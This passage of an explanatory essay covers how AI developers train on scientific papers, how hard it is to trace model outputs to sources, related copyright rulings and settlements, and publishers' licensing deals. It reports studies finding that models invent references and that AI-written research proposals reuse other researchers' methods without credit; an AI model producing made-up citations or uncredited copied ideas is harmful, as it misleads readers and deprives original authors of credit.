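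The terms also leave it unclear what a company does with the data. It could train a model to predict the text of a conversation, and the model might later repeat parts of it. It could keep only the user's questions and have a stronger model write new answers. Or it could turn the user's task into a practice problem for reinforcement learning. A model that practised on a problem from a draft might get better at similar problems without repeating any of the draft. Willison asks what companies mean when they say that data is "used to improve model performance", and whether his half-finished solution to a famous problem could help someone else finish it first.

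### What de-identification leaves in

To de-identify a text, a company removes details that point to a particular person, such as names, email addresses and account numbers. This can protect a patient who asks a chatbot about an illness, because the harm comes from other people learning who the patient is.

A mathematician with an unpublished proof has almost the opposite problem. If a company deletes Buckmaster's name from a draft, the draft still explains how to choose each layer so that the combined force stays smooth. He wanted to hold that method back for now, but he would like people to know that the work is his.

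De-identification may not hide the author. If only a handful of people are working on a method, an expert could guess whose draft it is from the mathematics alone. De-identification can also make a complaint harder to investigate, because a company that has removed the link between an account and its text may be unable to look up whether that user's drafts went into a model.

To protect an idea, a company has to keep the whole text out of training, or at least wait to train on it until the author has published. It could also let users mark a project as unpublished research. Users would have to trust the company to honour the label, as they already do with the opt-out.

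### What evidence would settle it

The account settings would be the easiest evidence to obtain. If Buckmaster and Alpöge used only business accounts, or opted out before they started, OpenAI's terms would have kept their drafts out of training. Otherwise, the drafts were eligible for training, but this would not show that OpenAI used them.

Training records could answer that. An independent auditor could compare the pair's drafts with OpenAI's training data in confidence, since neither side may want to hand its material to the other. Unusual wording would make a match easier to identify. Alpöge says that he and Buckmaster gave part of an unreleased Euler proof a name that led to puns such as "smooth criminale", which is unlikely to appear in anyone else's work on fluids. The auditor would also have to check any practice problems or synthetic text made from conversations, where the original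 wording might be gone.

Finding the drafts in the training data would still not show that they had helped. OpenAI could retrain the model without them, but this would be extremely expensive, and cheaper methods of tracing influence are less certain. The agents' logs might be more useful. They contain 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes, and could show whether the agents worked their way to the method from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers or started with an unpublished idea that they couldn't have read anywhere.

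In his blog post *A Modest Proposal*, Peter Woit of Columbia University suggests that mathematicians demand this kind of documentation from OpenAI, including which agents, training data and prompts it used, and when. He thinks it would help other people use the same methods and help resolve questions of priority. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all of its prompts. The prompts could show what its researchers told the agents, but not what the model had already learned in training.

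## Whether a model's output can be traced to its sources

Buckmaster still doesn't know whether OpenAI trained its model on his drafts, and contributors could ask the same about their published papers. If a chatbot explains our mathematician's theorem, it may be unclear whether it learned the theorem from the preprint, someone's lecture notes, or both. According to Merton, recognition is all that scientists keep when they publish, so it matters whether a trained model can still connect their work to their names.

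### Why an answer has no list of sources

Each passage in the training data slightly changes the model's internal numbers, and the next passage changes many of the same numbers again. By the end of training, each number reflects a great many documents, and the model contains no record of which documents changed it or by how much.

To answer a question, the model uses these numbers to calculate which word is likely to come next. In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, Mossel (2026) points out that this process produces words, not citations, and that current models generally can't recover which documents a passage came from. A model can write a list of references if asked, but it produces the list the same way, so some of the papers may not exist.

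Mossel also describes how credit can disappear without anyone lying. A chatbot tells the user that it searched for a result and couldn't find it anywhere, and the user then announces the result as new. The chatbot itself rarely claims to have discovered anything. Decker uses the term "citation laundering" for a later stage, when people cite the AI's output instead of the original source.

### Matching the answer against the training text

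The most direct method is to check whether parts of an answer appear word for word in the training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a public tool that does this for the Allen Institute's models. It works in five steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that also occur in the training data, without running past the end of a sentence.
2. Keep the stretches that are long and contain unusual words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
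3. Fetch up to ten training documents that contain each stretch.
4. Merge stretches that overlap and extracts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how closely their wording fits the whole conversation.

The tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds. It is fast because the training text is sorted in advance, like a dictionary, so the program can go almost straight to the right place. It needs 40 terabytes of disk space but none of the specialised chips used for training. Commercial developers could therefore afford to offer something similar, but they would have to run it on their own training data, which most of them keep secret.

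A match proves that the words were in the training data, which could be important evidence if they are a distinctive phrase from an unpublished draft. But it doesn't prove that the model learned the phrase from the matching document, and the tool's developers warn users not to treat such documents as causes of the answer or as citations for it.

Finding no match proves even less, because a model can explain an idea in new words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but it fell far behind a method designed for code on snippets longer than 15, because every new name broke the match. Renaming a function from $f$ to $g$ in a proof would cause the same problem. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to study a model's moral judgements. Only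 about 1% of the copied words were in the model's final decisions, and 86% were in the reasoning before them.

### Estimating what would change without a document

A better test of whether a paper mattered would be to retrain the model without it and ask the same question again. Nobody can afford to do this for each of millions of papers. Influence functions, a technique borrowed from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. The basic formula is

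$$I(z, q) = \nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $z$ is a training document, $q$ is the answer we want to explain, and $L$ measures how badly the model predicts a text. The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ lists how the error on the document would change if each of the model's numbers went up slightly, and $\nabla L(q)$ does the same for the answer. The Hessian matrix $H$ describes how the average training error curves as these numbers change, which determines how far they would move if the document were removed from the training data. A positive score means the model would be worse at producing the answer without the document.

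Suppose a model is one number, the average of 100 training examples, which is 4. Let the error be half the squared difference between the model's number and the right one. We want to know whether the training example 9 helps the model when the right answer is 5. The gradients are $4-5=-1$ and $4-9=-5$, and $H$ is 1, so the score is 5. Dividing by the 100 examples gives a predicted rise in error of 0.05 if we remove the 9. Removing it lowers the average to 3.95 and raises the error by 0.052, which is close to the estimate.

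The formula is much harder to apply to language models. It assumes that training continued until no small change to the model would reduce the error, but developers usually stop before that. The Hessian also has one entry for every pair of numbers in the model. Creative Commons' *Attribution in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that today's models often have more than 3 trillion numbers. A model with 3 trillion would need $9 \times 10^{24}$ entries, far too many to store. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) notes that even the gradient for a single document is as large as the model. Researchers therefore use compressed approximations. Anthropic applied one to models with about 50 billion numbers in 2023, according to *TiKMiX* (2025).

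The approximations can run on large models, but they aren't very accurate even on small ones. In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) compared several attribution methods, including their own, which estimates influence from changes in the model's internal activity instead of from gradients. They measured how well each method's predictions correlated with the real effect of training on different subsets of the data, where 1 would be a perfect score. Their own method did best, scoring between 0.16 and 0.18. On the largest model, which had 1.38 billion parameters, it took 9.9 hours, and the strongest competitor was too slow to finish. That model's training data came to 18.2 billion tokens, and the mix for Olmo 3 was more than 300 times as large.

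In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions find the training documents behind a model's output. They trained small models with and without the sentences that linked two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. They considered only the facts that the full model had learned and the other had not, which gave them good reason to think the missing sentences mattered. On average, at most 35% of the ten sentences each method ranked highest mentioned both names. With Wikipedia as the training data, the best figure was 26%, and many of the other sentences mentioned just one of the names. The methods did better on grammar, with up to 86% for one construction.

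These models were tiny by current standards, but results from larger ones are no more encouraging. In a study by Ruis and colleagues of models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential only 30% to 55% of the time. Sindlinger and colleagues, who cite the study, warn that paying people based on such influence scores could be unfair.

Even with better approximations, if ten papers contain the same theorem, each could get a score near zero, because removing any one of them would barely change the model. Methods based on the Shapley value, which *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) lists among the alternatives, would divide the credit among the ten, but would take even more computation.

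Influence also differs from scientific credit. The model might have learned our mathematician's theorem mostly from a popular set of lecture notes. A perfect influence function would point to the notes, while mathematicians would credit the person who proved the theorem. Influence scores could help divide income among the people whose text was useful, but they are unsuitable for deciding who proved a result first.

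### Looking papers up and citing them

Retrieval avoids the need to trace an answer back to training data by giving the model sources to read when someone asks a question. The system turns the question into a search, fetches relevant papers or web pages, and divides them into short extracts, each with an identifier. The model then writes an answer based on the extracts and puts each extract's identifier next to the claims it supports. The software turns the identifiers into links.

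With retrieval, the user can click a link and check whether the source supports the claim. A good search may also lead to the original paper, so the right person can get credit even if the model first learned a theorem elsewhere. Retrieval is therefore much more useful for scientific credit than influence scores, and it already works with the largest models.

A link in a model's answer doesn't show where the answer came from. A model might produce a proof it learned in training and then cite a paper that happens to contain the same proof. Creative Commons therefore describes these citations as corroboration. It is optimistic that they will improve, but it reports a study by the AI Disclosures Project in which more than 30% of answers from leading models with web search cited no sources. The best systems did much better, so the project's researchers blamed design choices as well as technical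 limits. The difficulty of tracing what a model learned in training doesn't excuse a developer for omitting a link to a page its system has just read.

Mossel notes that even with retrieval, a model's claims don't always match the documents it cites. For example, an AI proof might cite a theorem in a real book that turns out not to contain quite what the proof needs, and a reader without the book might never notice.

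AI tools also tend to favour papers that are already famous. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, report that language models cite a few well-known papers and, without retrieval, often invent references. People who use these tools don't necessarily do the same, since the AI users whom Kusumegi and colleagues studied did not cite only the classics. Researchers whose work is obscure are most at risk of going uncredited. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 once proved a known inequality by a new route, apparently unaware of the original paper, which few people had cited.

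### Plagiarism in AI-written research

In their main study, Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to examine 50 AI-written research documents, assume that ideas might have been copied, and look for the sources. Earlier studies had asked experts how original AI-written research proposals seemed. The 13 experts rated each document on a five-point scale. A 5 meant that the method matched one or two earlier papers point by point, and a 4 meant that much of it came from two or three papers without credit.

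Gupta and Pruthi then contacted the researchers who wrote those earlier papers. For 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%, these researchers confirmed the expert's judgement. Including cases that nobody could confirm, the experts flagged 18 documents, or 36%. In the tests of automatic detectors, Turnitin, which many universities use to check essays, caught none of the plagiarism. It looks for similar wording, so it tends to miss ideas described in new words. OpenScholar, an AI tool that searches research papers, also caught none.

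The sample had only 50 documents, so the true rate could easily be 15% or 35%. The developers of AI Scientist, a system that writes entire papers, have also argued that many of the missing citations were the kind of omission human authors often make.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) gives some support to this reply. It compared AI-written proposals from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 1,136 human papers from 2026, and found that the human papers repeated an earlier approach or research plan many times more often. But some of the human papers continued their authors' own previous work, and the comparison measured similarity, not missing credit. Using an old method and citing it is ordinary scientific practice, whereas Gupta and Pruthi objected to documents that used other people's methods without saying so.

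Detectors have improved since then, at least under easy conditions. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model disguise each of 95 published papers as a new proposal in four ways. One existing check rejected all 380 disguised papers, but it also rejected 96% of a set of ideas that researchers had gone on to develop, so it was useless as a filter. The new check caught 367 of the 380, named the right source for 366 of them, and rejected only 1.5% of the ideas that researchers had developed. But each test searched a pool of at most 20 papers that included the original. A real search has to find the original among millions, which may be the hardest part.

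### The duty to cite a known result

An August 2024 *Nature* editorial called attribution "the currency by which science operates" and noted that CC BY makes it a condition of reuse, according to the extract in The Living Library's *AI firms must play fair when they use academic data in training*. The editorial also said that attribution is impossible when a large commercial model draws on millions of sources for one answer. If both claims are right, developers have accepted a condition they can't meet, although whether the condition applies to training at all is a separate legal question.

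The editorial is right that nobody can list everything that shaped a model's answer, but the same is true of a human author's work. A mathematician's way of thinking comes from teachers, textbooks and hundreds of half-remembered talks, and journals don't require a list of them. Defenders of AI companies can fairly say that a model that has learned how mathematicians write shouldn't need to cite them all. Even Mossel, who accuses models of "automated plagiarism", accepts that common knowledge needs no credit.

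Scientific custom is much stricter about specific results. Our mathematician can use the product rule without a citation, but has to cite a lemma from a colleague's recent paper. If the whole theorem turns out to be in a paper from 1974, the mathematician has to say so, even after finding the proof independently. This duty applies wherever the idea came from. An author can fulfil it by searching the literature, without knowing how a model was trained, so leaving out a known result isn't excused because a model's output can't be traced to its training data.

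Tracing a model's output to its sources depends heavily on how well the literature is searched, as the problems of Paul Erdős show. He left more than a thousand of them scattered across his papers. A public website lists them as open or solved, but some are listed as open only because nobody has noticed the solution. In the report on GPT-5, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe how the model found published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which an AI system screened 700 problems listed as open. Experts judged that it had dealt with 13, but eight of those already had solutions in the literature. A public register of AI work on the problems lists roughly 60 results by AI alone with no comparable earlier work, and about 25 more for which somebody found such work only afterwards.

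A careless announcement could easily deprive an earlier author of credit, but the same AI tools can also find that author's work. The search is never conclusive. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that when AI solved the problem, a volunteer with a good record of finding forgotten solutions looked for one and found nothing, though one might still exist. Human authors face the same uncertainty, and their colleagues don't usually blame them for missing an obscure paper after a serious search.

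Methods are harder to credit than theorems, because the same trick can appear in unrelated problems under different names. *Long runs of integers with small prime factors* (2026) is an example of careful attribution. Its author asked Claude Fable 5.1 to improve a bound by Erdős and three colleagues, compared the resulting proof with theirs, and told readers which parts followed it. To test whether the model had needed another, related paper, the author started a new session without it. The model still found a bound of the same order, though a weaker one, by a different argument. This is decent evidence that the model didn't need the paper in front of it, but the paper could still have been in its training data.

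That took one person several days for one result. Northwestern University's *Policing Plagiarism of Ideas in Generative AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026), which summarises a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, puts the responsibility on scientists who use the tools. This makes sense for a researcher who publishes a paper under their own name. By the same reasoning, a company that publishes hundreds of AI-written papers should do the search itself, since it has the computing power and chose to publish. A student who only wants a lemma explained isn't publishing and probably won't search, so the mathematician's name will appear only if the developer has built the chatbot to look for it.

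## What the law requires and who gets paid

Scientists expect one another to cite known results, but no court enforces that custom. The law that matters most for AI training is copyright, which protects a paper's wording but lets anyone use a theorem in it. Researchers mostly complain about losing credit or being beaten to a result, and copyright rarely helps with either. When developers do pay, the money goes to the rights holder, often a publisher.

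### What copyright protects in a paper

A copyright owner can stop other people from copying a text, publishing a translation of it or paraphrasing it too closely. The US Copyright Act excludes from protection any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", and most other countries have a similar rule. Our mathematician's copyright covers the sentences of the proof, the introduction and the worked examples, but not the theorem or the logic of the argument. A colleague can therefore rewrite the proof in their own words in a textbook without permission.

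In *Baker v. Selden* (1879), the US Supreme Court held that copyright in a book explaining a new way of keeping accounts gave nobody control over the method. The court added that the same is true of a book on mathematics, whose methods any engineer may use.

Hard work makes no difference. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court let a publisher copy a telephone company's alphabetical listings, because names and numbers are facts and there is nothing creative about alphabetical order. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that spends ten years measuring melting points has no copyright in the numbers. (The EU has a separate right that protects some databases if somebody invested heavily in them.)

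Copyright therefore gives Buckmaster little help. It protected his unpublished drafts from the moment he typed them, but not his way of choosing each layer of the fluid. If OpenAI had learned the method from his drafts and written its own proof, his best arguments would probably have come from the company's terms of service.

Wording can be hard to separate from ideas when a text is short. *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, which the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit decided on 29 September 2026, was about headnotes, the short summaries that editors at the legal database Westlaw write for each point of law in a judge's opinion. Anyone may copy the opinions themselves. The editors' guidelines tell them to keep to 800 characters where possible and generally to follow the court's own language, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) writes in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp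 v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), she still found a "creative spark" in the headnotes because editors choose which point to cover and which facts to include.

Under the merger doctrine, US courts may refuse to protect the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways, since protecting the wording would amount to protecting the idea. Hansen argues in Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court got merger wrong. This matters to researchers because there are also only a few accurate ways to state a theorem. The ruling doesn't give anyone ownership of such a statement, but it might help a publisher that claimed copyright in one-paragraph summaries of papers.

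Copyright applies to training because a developer has to copy the whole text, even if only the ideas in it are useful. The legal dispute is about these copies, which readers never see.

### Fair use in the United States

A developer in the United States may copy a work without a licence if the copying is fair use. Judges weigh four factors:

- the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the work instead of replacing it
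- the nature of the work, since factual writing gets less protection than fiction
- how much of the work the user copied, and how important that part was
- the effect on the market for the work, or on its value

No formula combines them, but judges usually give most weight to purpose and market effect.

Judge William Alsup decided *Bartz v. Anthropic* in June 2025. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. It had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use, and so was scanning the books the company had bought. He rejected the authors' concern that Claude would produce competing books, comparing it to a complaint about schools teaching children to write well. But he held that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use.

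Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors' suit over Meta's Llama models. He also considered training highly transformative, and Meta won. But he thought Alsup had given too little weight to market harm. A model can flood the market with competing books without copying a sentence from the books it was trained on, and Chhabria expected that this would often make training without permission illegal. The thirteen authors lost largely because they had barely argued this point and had no evidence for it, and the decision applies only to them.

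The third case involved a much simpler product. Ross, a start-up founded by three computer science students from Toronto, wanted to answer lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a question and four to six passages labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The contractor turned thousands of Westlaw's headnotes into questions, and the "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The trial judge found that 2,243 headnotes had clearly been copied. Ross advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched to it.

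| | *Bartz v. Anthropic* | *Kadrey v. Meta* | *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Chatbot | Language models | Search engine that writes no text |
| Purpose | Highly transformative | Highly transformative | "Minimally transformative at best" |
| Harm to the market | None that counts | Possible, but the authors didn't prove it | Ross competed directly with Westlaw |
| Was the training fair use? | Yes | Yes, on the evidence presented | No |

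The purpose and market factors favoured Thomson Reuters in the trial court, while the other two favoured Ross, as the law firm Jenner & Block explains. The same judge had thought in 2023 that Ross might have a fair use defence. According to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), he changed his mind partly because Ross hadn't shown that there was no potential market for training data. The authors who sued Meta also lost for lack of evidence about the market. The outcome of such cases may depend heavily on which side a judge expects to produce that evidence.

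The Third Circuit upheld his decision and noted that Ross's system was not generative AI. Even so, copyright lawyers expect to test the ruling's reach in other AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Madigan (2026) sides with copyright owners in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. A general chatbot resembles a journal much less than Ross's system resembled Westlaw. But if a company trained a literature-search tool on a publisher's abstracts and sold it to that publisher's customers, its case would closely resemble Ross's.

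### Whether a lost licence fee counts as harm

The rulings also conflict over whether a copyright owner suffers harm when a developer trains on a work without paying for a licence. Alsup and Chhabria both said that the lost fee doesn't count as harm. Any owner can claim a lost fee, so if that were enough, hardly any copying would be fair use.

The Third Circuit took a different view, finding that "the market for licensing headnotes as text to train AI is rapidly developing" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*). Thomson Reuters was already training its own products on headnotes, and the court held that a lack of licences to other companies didn't disprove that a market existed. Mills overstates this as a general rule that training is never fair use where a licensing market exists, because the court also relied on Ross's aim of replacing Westlaw.

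An older precedent from science is *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), in which another appeals court considered a chemist at the oil company Texaco who had photocopied eight articles from the *Journal of Catalysis* for his files. The court ruled against Texaco, partly because companies could already buy photocopying licences through a clearing house. It tried to avoid the circular argument by counting only licensing markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. The journal had not paid the authors, and the publishers held the copyright, so any licence fee would go to the publishers.

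If other courts follow the Third Circuit, every deal between a publisher and a developer will help prove that a licensing market exists, which will make unlicensed training harder to defend. This would do little for authors who post free preprints. They have some of the weakest claims, because they have no sales to lose, nobody usually pays for their papers, and scientific writing is mostly factual.

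Mills describes the Ross decision as the first by a federal appeals court on fair use in AI training, so no appeals court had yet ruled on a generative model. For now, a developer has a good fair use argument in the United States if it downloads free papers lawfully from arXiv, and a weaker one if it takes paywalled papers from a pirate library. Getting around a technical barrier can also be illegal in itself, and Canadian news publishers made that claim in their October 2026 lawsuit against Anthropic.

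### The EU's two exceptions and the UK's one

EU law has two copyright exceptions for text and data mining, both in a 2019 directive, but no general fair use test. The directive defines text and data mining as automated analysis of digital text and data to find such things as patterns, trends and correlations.

Article 3 lets universities, other research organisations, libraries and museums copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. A publisher can't take this right away by contract. If a university library subscribes to a chemistry journal, the university's researchers may mine every article in it, even if the subscription terms forbid mining. The exception does not cover a research organisation if a company controls it and gets preferential access to its results.

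Article 4 lets anyone, including for-profit companies, copy lawfully accessible works for mining. But copyright owners can opt out by reserving their rights "in an appropriate manner", which for online material includes machine-readable signals. If they do, a company needs a licence. Neither article requires anyone to pay the authors.

Lawmakers drafted the directive before chatbots became common, and some lawyers doubt that mining includes training a model that writes text. The EU's AI Act (2024) suggests that it does by requiring developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs under Article 4 of the directive. The Act's introductory notes say that this requirement should apply to any model sold in the EU, wherever the developer trained it.

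Opting out is awkward for individual researchers. Our mathematician can't edit the crawler instructions on arXiv's servers, and a sentence in the paper may not be enough. A similar problem arose in Hamburg, where a photographer sued LAION, a non-profit that had compiled a free dataset of links to billions of images. In December 2025 the appeals court ruled for LAION, holding that a notice in ordinary English on the picture agency's website was not a machine-readable opt-out by the standards of 2021, when LAION downloaded the photograph. The court also held that LAION could rely on the research exception, even though companies would be able to use its dataset later. Those companies would still need an exception or a licence for their own copying.

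The exceptions might not protect a developer whose model memorises a text. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models could reproduce the lyrics of nine German songs nearly word for word. The court held that the models contained copies of the lyrics and that the mining exception didn't cover those copies. If higher courts agree, a developer could be liable for a model that had memorised a whole proof, but not for one that had only learned the theorem.

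In the UK, researchers with lawful access may copy works for computational analysis, but only for non-commercial research. As in Article 3, a contract can't take this right away. Companies have no equivalent, and the government's plan for a broader exception with an opt-out met overwhelming opposition, as Kochetkov reports. But British law may not apply to a company that trains its models abroad. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), the High Court in London held that an image model was not itself an infringing copy, because it didn't store the pictures. This is nearly the opposite of the Munich court's view of language models, although the two courts applied different laws to different evidence. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal.

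### When CC BY requires credit

CC BY usually doesn't oblige a developer to credit researchers for training on their papers, though many researchers believe it does. The credit condition applies only to people who share the paper, or an adapted version of it, with the public, so it doesn't cover a developer that copies the paper onto its own servers.

| What a developer does with a CC BY paper | Does the licence require credit? |
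|---|---|
| Copies it and trains a model on it | No |
| Publishes a dataset that includes it | Yes, unless an exception applies |
| Runs a chatbot that repeats a long passage | Yes, unless an exception applies |
| Runs a chatbot that explains the theorem in new words | No |

Publishing the model itself might count as sharing the passages it has memorised if it contains copies of them, as the Munich court held. It probably wouldn't if the High Court's reasoning about image models also applies to text.

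Under the terms of a Creative Commons licence, its conditions don't apply to any use covered by a copyright exception such as fair use. A reviewer who quotes two sentences from a CC BY paper relies on this rule. Creative Commons included it so that authors couldn't use the licences to take away freedoms the public already had, but it now also helps AI companies.

Exceptions matter more for papers under stricter licences. To train on CC BY-NC papers or papers under arXiv's default licence, a company must rely on fair use in the United States or Article 4 in the EU. If a court decided that the exception didn't apply, the company would have infringed the copyright in these papers, but not in the CC BY papers copied alongside them. An author who chooses CC BY therefore gives up this infringement claim in return for a right to credit, which training rarely triggers.

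Even a clear breach may not have serious consequences. The licence ends automatically if somebody shares a paper without credit, but under version 4.0 it comes back if they fix the problem within 30 days of discovering it. The *Nature* editorial was right that attribution is a condition of CC BY, but the condition covers much less than scientific custom does. The licence doesn't generally require developers to try to trace their models' answers well enough to give credit, and whether they could is a technical question.

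### What publishers sell to developers

Publishers can offer developers more certainty than fair use does, along with clean files and papers from behind paywalls. In May 2024 Informa, which owns Taylor & Francis, told investors that Microsoft would pay an initial $10 million for access to its academic content, with further payments in each of the next three years. Other companies could buy the same access. Informa said the agreement limited how much text Microsoft's systems could reproduce and recognised the importance of citing sources. By July, Informa had made another deal and raised its forecast for the year to $75 million, the figure Waibel and Hansen report.

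Some Taylor & Francis authors learned of the Microsoft deal from the news. They complained that nobody had asked them, offered them a way to opt out or promised them extra money, and the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, took up their case. Taylor & Francis answered that it was protecting the integrity of their work and would pay royalties according to their contracts.

Wiley made two deals worth $44 million in total. An unnamed technology company paid $23 million to train on older academic and professional books, and Wiley expected another $21 million from the second deal. Wiley promised authors royalties under their existing contracts and confirmed that they couldn't opt out.

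Other publishers have given authors a choice. Cambridge University Press asked its authors to opt in. In 2025, Johns Hopkins University Press let its authors opt out and told them to expect less than $100 per book. HarperCollins, a trade publisher, offered some non-fiction authors $2,500 per book for a three-year licence. These examples show that publishers can ask authors, at least for thousands of books rather than millions of articles.

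More recent deals often let AI tools look papers up when somebody asks a question. In 2025 Wiley announced partnerships of this kind with Perplexity and Anthropic. In a larger deal in October 2026, publishers agreed to give a start-up's AI agents access to 20 million papers and charge for each use (Times Higher Education, *Publishers to share 20 million research papers with AI start-up*, 2026). Clarke & Esposito's *Separation* (2026) notes the rise of marketplaces where developers can buy content.

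Charging by use could be better for authors than selling a collection for training. The publisher has to count each use for billing, so it could tell authors how often AI tools used their papers, or pay them a share. But the share would probably be small. At a hypothetical five cents per use, a paper used 200 times a year would earn $10 a year to divide between the publisher and the authors.

Clarke & Esposito also report that Informa plans to separate Taylor & Francis from the rest of its business. Authors who have signed over their copyright can't expect a say in the separation, even though the new company's managers will decide which developers get the authors' work. In most countries the copyright lasts until 70 years after the author's death.

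Publishers rarely release the contracts. Doug Way advised librarians at a November 2026 conference to pay attention to what publishers tell investors on earnings calls, according to Research Information's *Charleston 2026* (2026). Authors could do the same, but publishers give totals on these calls and do not list whose papers they have sold.

### The $1.5 billion Bartz settlement

Anthropic won on the training claim in *Bartz* but still faced a trial over the pirated books. US courts can award between $750 and $150,000 for each work that a defendant deliberately infringed, even if the owner doesn't prove a financial loss. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 before legal fees for each of roughly 482,000 books. Court-awarded damages for those books could have ranged from about $362 million to $72 billion.

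A book qualified for payment only if it was in one of two pirate collections that Anthropic had downloaded, had an ISBN or an Amazon identifier, and had been registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. The owner also had to have registered it either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Because of these rules, more than seven million pirated copies, many of them duplicates, led to payment for only 482,000 books.

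For trade books and books from university presses, the author and publisher split the money equally unless they tell the administrator otherwise. Textbook authors and their publishers have to state their shares, based on their contracts. An author who owns all the rights, as with a self-published book, keeps the whole payment. If our mathematician had written a qualifying monograph for a university press, their half would come to about $1,500 before fees.

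A judge gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books on 20 July 2026. By then, authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reports that the judge rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' share too large. According to the official Bartz v Anthropic Settlement Site, the first payments were expected in the week of 23 November and would cover about 70% of each award. The rest is due after Anthropic makes its final payment into the fund.

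In the settlement, Anthropic paid for downloading and keeping pirated copies, not for training, which Alsup had held was lawful. It got no licence for future training, and authors kept the right to sue over what Claude writes. A developer that buys one copy of each book and scans it would owe nothing extra under Alsup's ruling.

Journal articles didn't qualify because they don't have book numbers, even though Library Genesis, one of the two pirate collections, also offers tens of millions of research papers. Researchers also rarely register their papers with the US Copyright Office. Without timely registration, an author can't claim the fixed minimum of $750 and would have to prove an actual loss or show that the developer made money from that particular paper. The loss on a preprint that was already free is close to zero.

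### Payment follows the rights

| Work | Who usually controls the rights | What the author usually gets |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint under arXiv's default licence | The author | Nothing |
| CC BY article | The author, who has already licensed everyone | Nothing |
| Paywalled journal article in an AI deal | The publisher | Usually nothing |
| Academic book in an AI deal | The publisher | A royalty set by the contract |
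| Book in the Bartz settlement | The author and publisher | Often half of about $3,100, before fees |

Book authors do better than scientists because their contracts normally promise them royalties. US law therefore treats them as "beneficial" owners even when they have signed over the copyright, and the settlement covers both beneficial and legal owners. A scientist who signs a journal's standard form usually gets no royalty and so is not a beneficial owner. Scientists lost little money this way when nobody would have paid them anyway, but now that AI developers are buyers, the publisher gets all the money under the same form.

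An author can avoid this by publishing under CC BY, but that doesn't bring in any money either, because nobody then has to pay for the right to train on the paper. A publisher can still charge for delivering CC BY papers in a convenient format, and the licence doesn't oblige it to share the income. A university may already have paid the same publisher thousands of dollars to make the paper open.

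Publishers say they organise peer review, correct and preserve the record, and have contracts that entitle them to license the work. They also argue that developers will get hold of the papers anyway, so a deal that limits copying and calls for citations is better than none. Some journals belong to scientific societies, which spend their income on conferences and students. These are reasonable grounds for paying publishers some of the money, but weaker grounds for paying them all of it, since researchers write and review the articles, mostly without payment from the journal. An author who signed a form in 2005 agreed to let the publisher sell the article to readers, with no idea that it might help train a commercial model.

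Authors would not get rich from a fairer split. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a publisher sold three million articles to a developer for $30 million, or $10 per article. If the publisher gave half to the authors, five co-authors would get a dollar each, and, as with a levy, paying them might cost more than that. But the publisher could easily afford to email all five before the sale, tell them who the buyer was and let them refuse.

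## Whether people go on sharing

AI developers and their critics both need researchers to keep publishing. The developers want new papers to train future models, and the critics want the shared literature to survive. If AI makes people share less, everyone who reads papers loses, including the developers.

### Publishing now or waiting

Suppose a researcher has solved part of a problem. If she posts the partial result now, she earns credit worth 10. But the paper shows everybody where to look next, and with probability $p$ a developer finishes the problem before she does, in which case she loses 15. Assume for now that she gains and loses nothing by waiting. Posting is worth $10 - 15p$ on average, so she waits if $p$ is more than two thirds.

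Better AI tools don't affect her choice. Suppose they are worth 20 to her. One paper makes almost no difference to a model, so she gets the tools whether or not she posts. With the tools included, posting is worth $30 - 15p$ and waiting is worth 20, so she still waits if $p$ is more than two thirds. A researcher can therefore gain a lot from AI and still have good reason to keep a result to herself. If everyone did this, the tools might get worse, but she couldn't prevent that by posting one paper.

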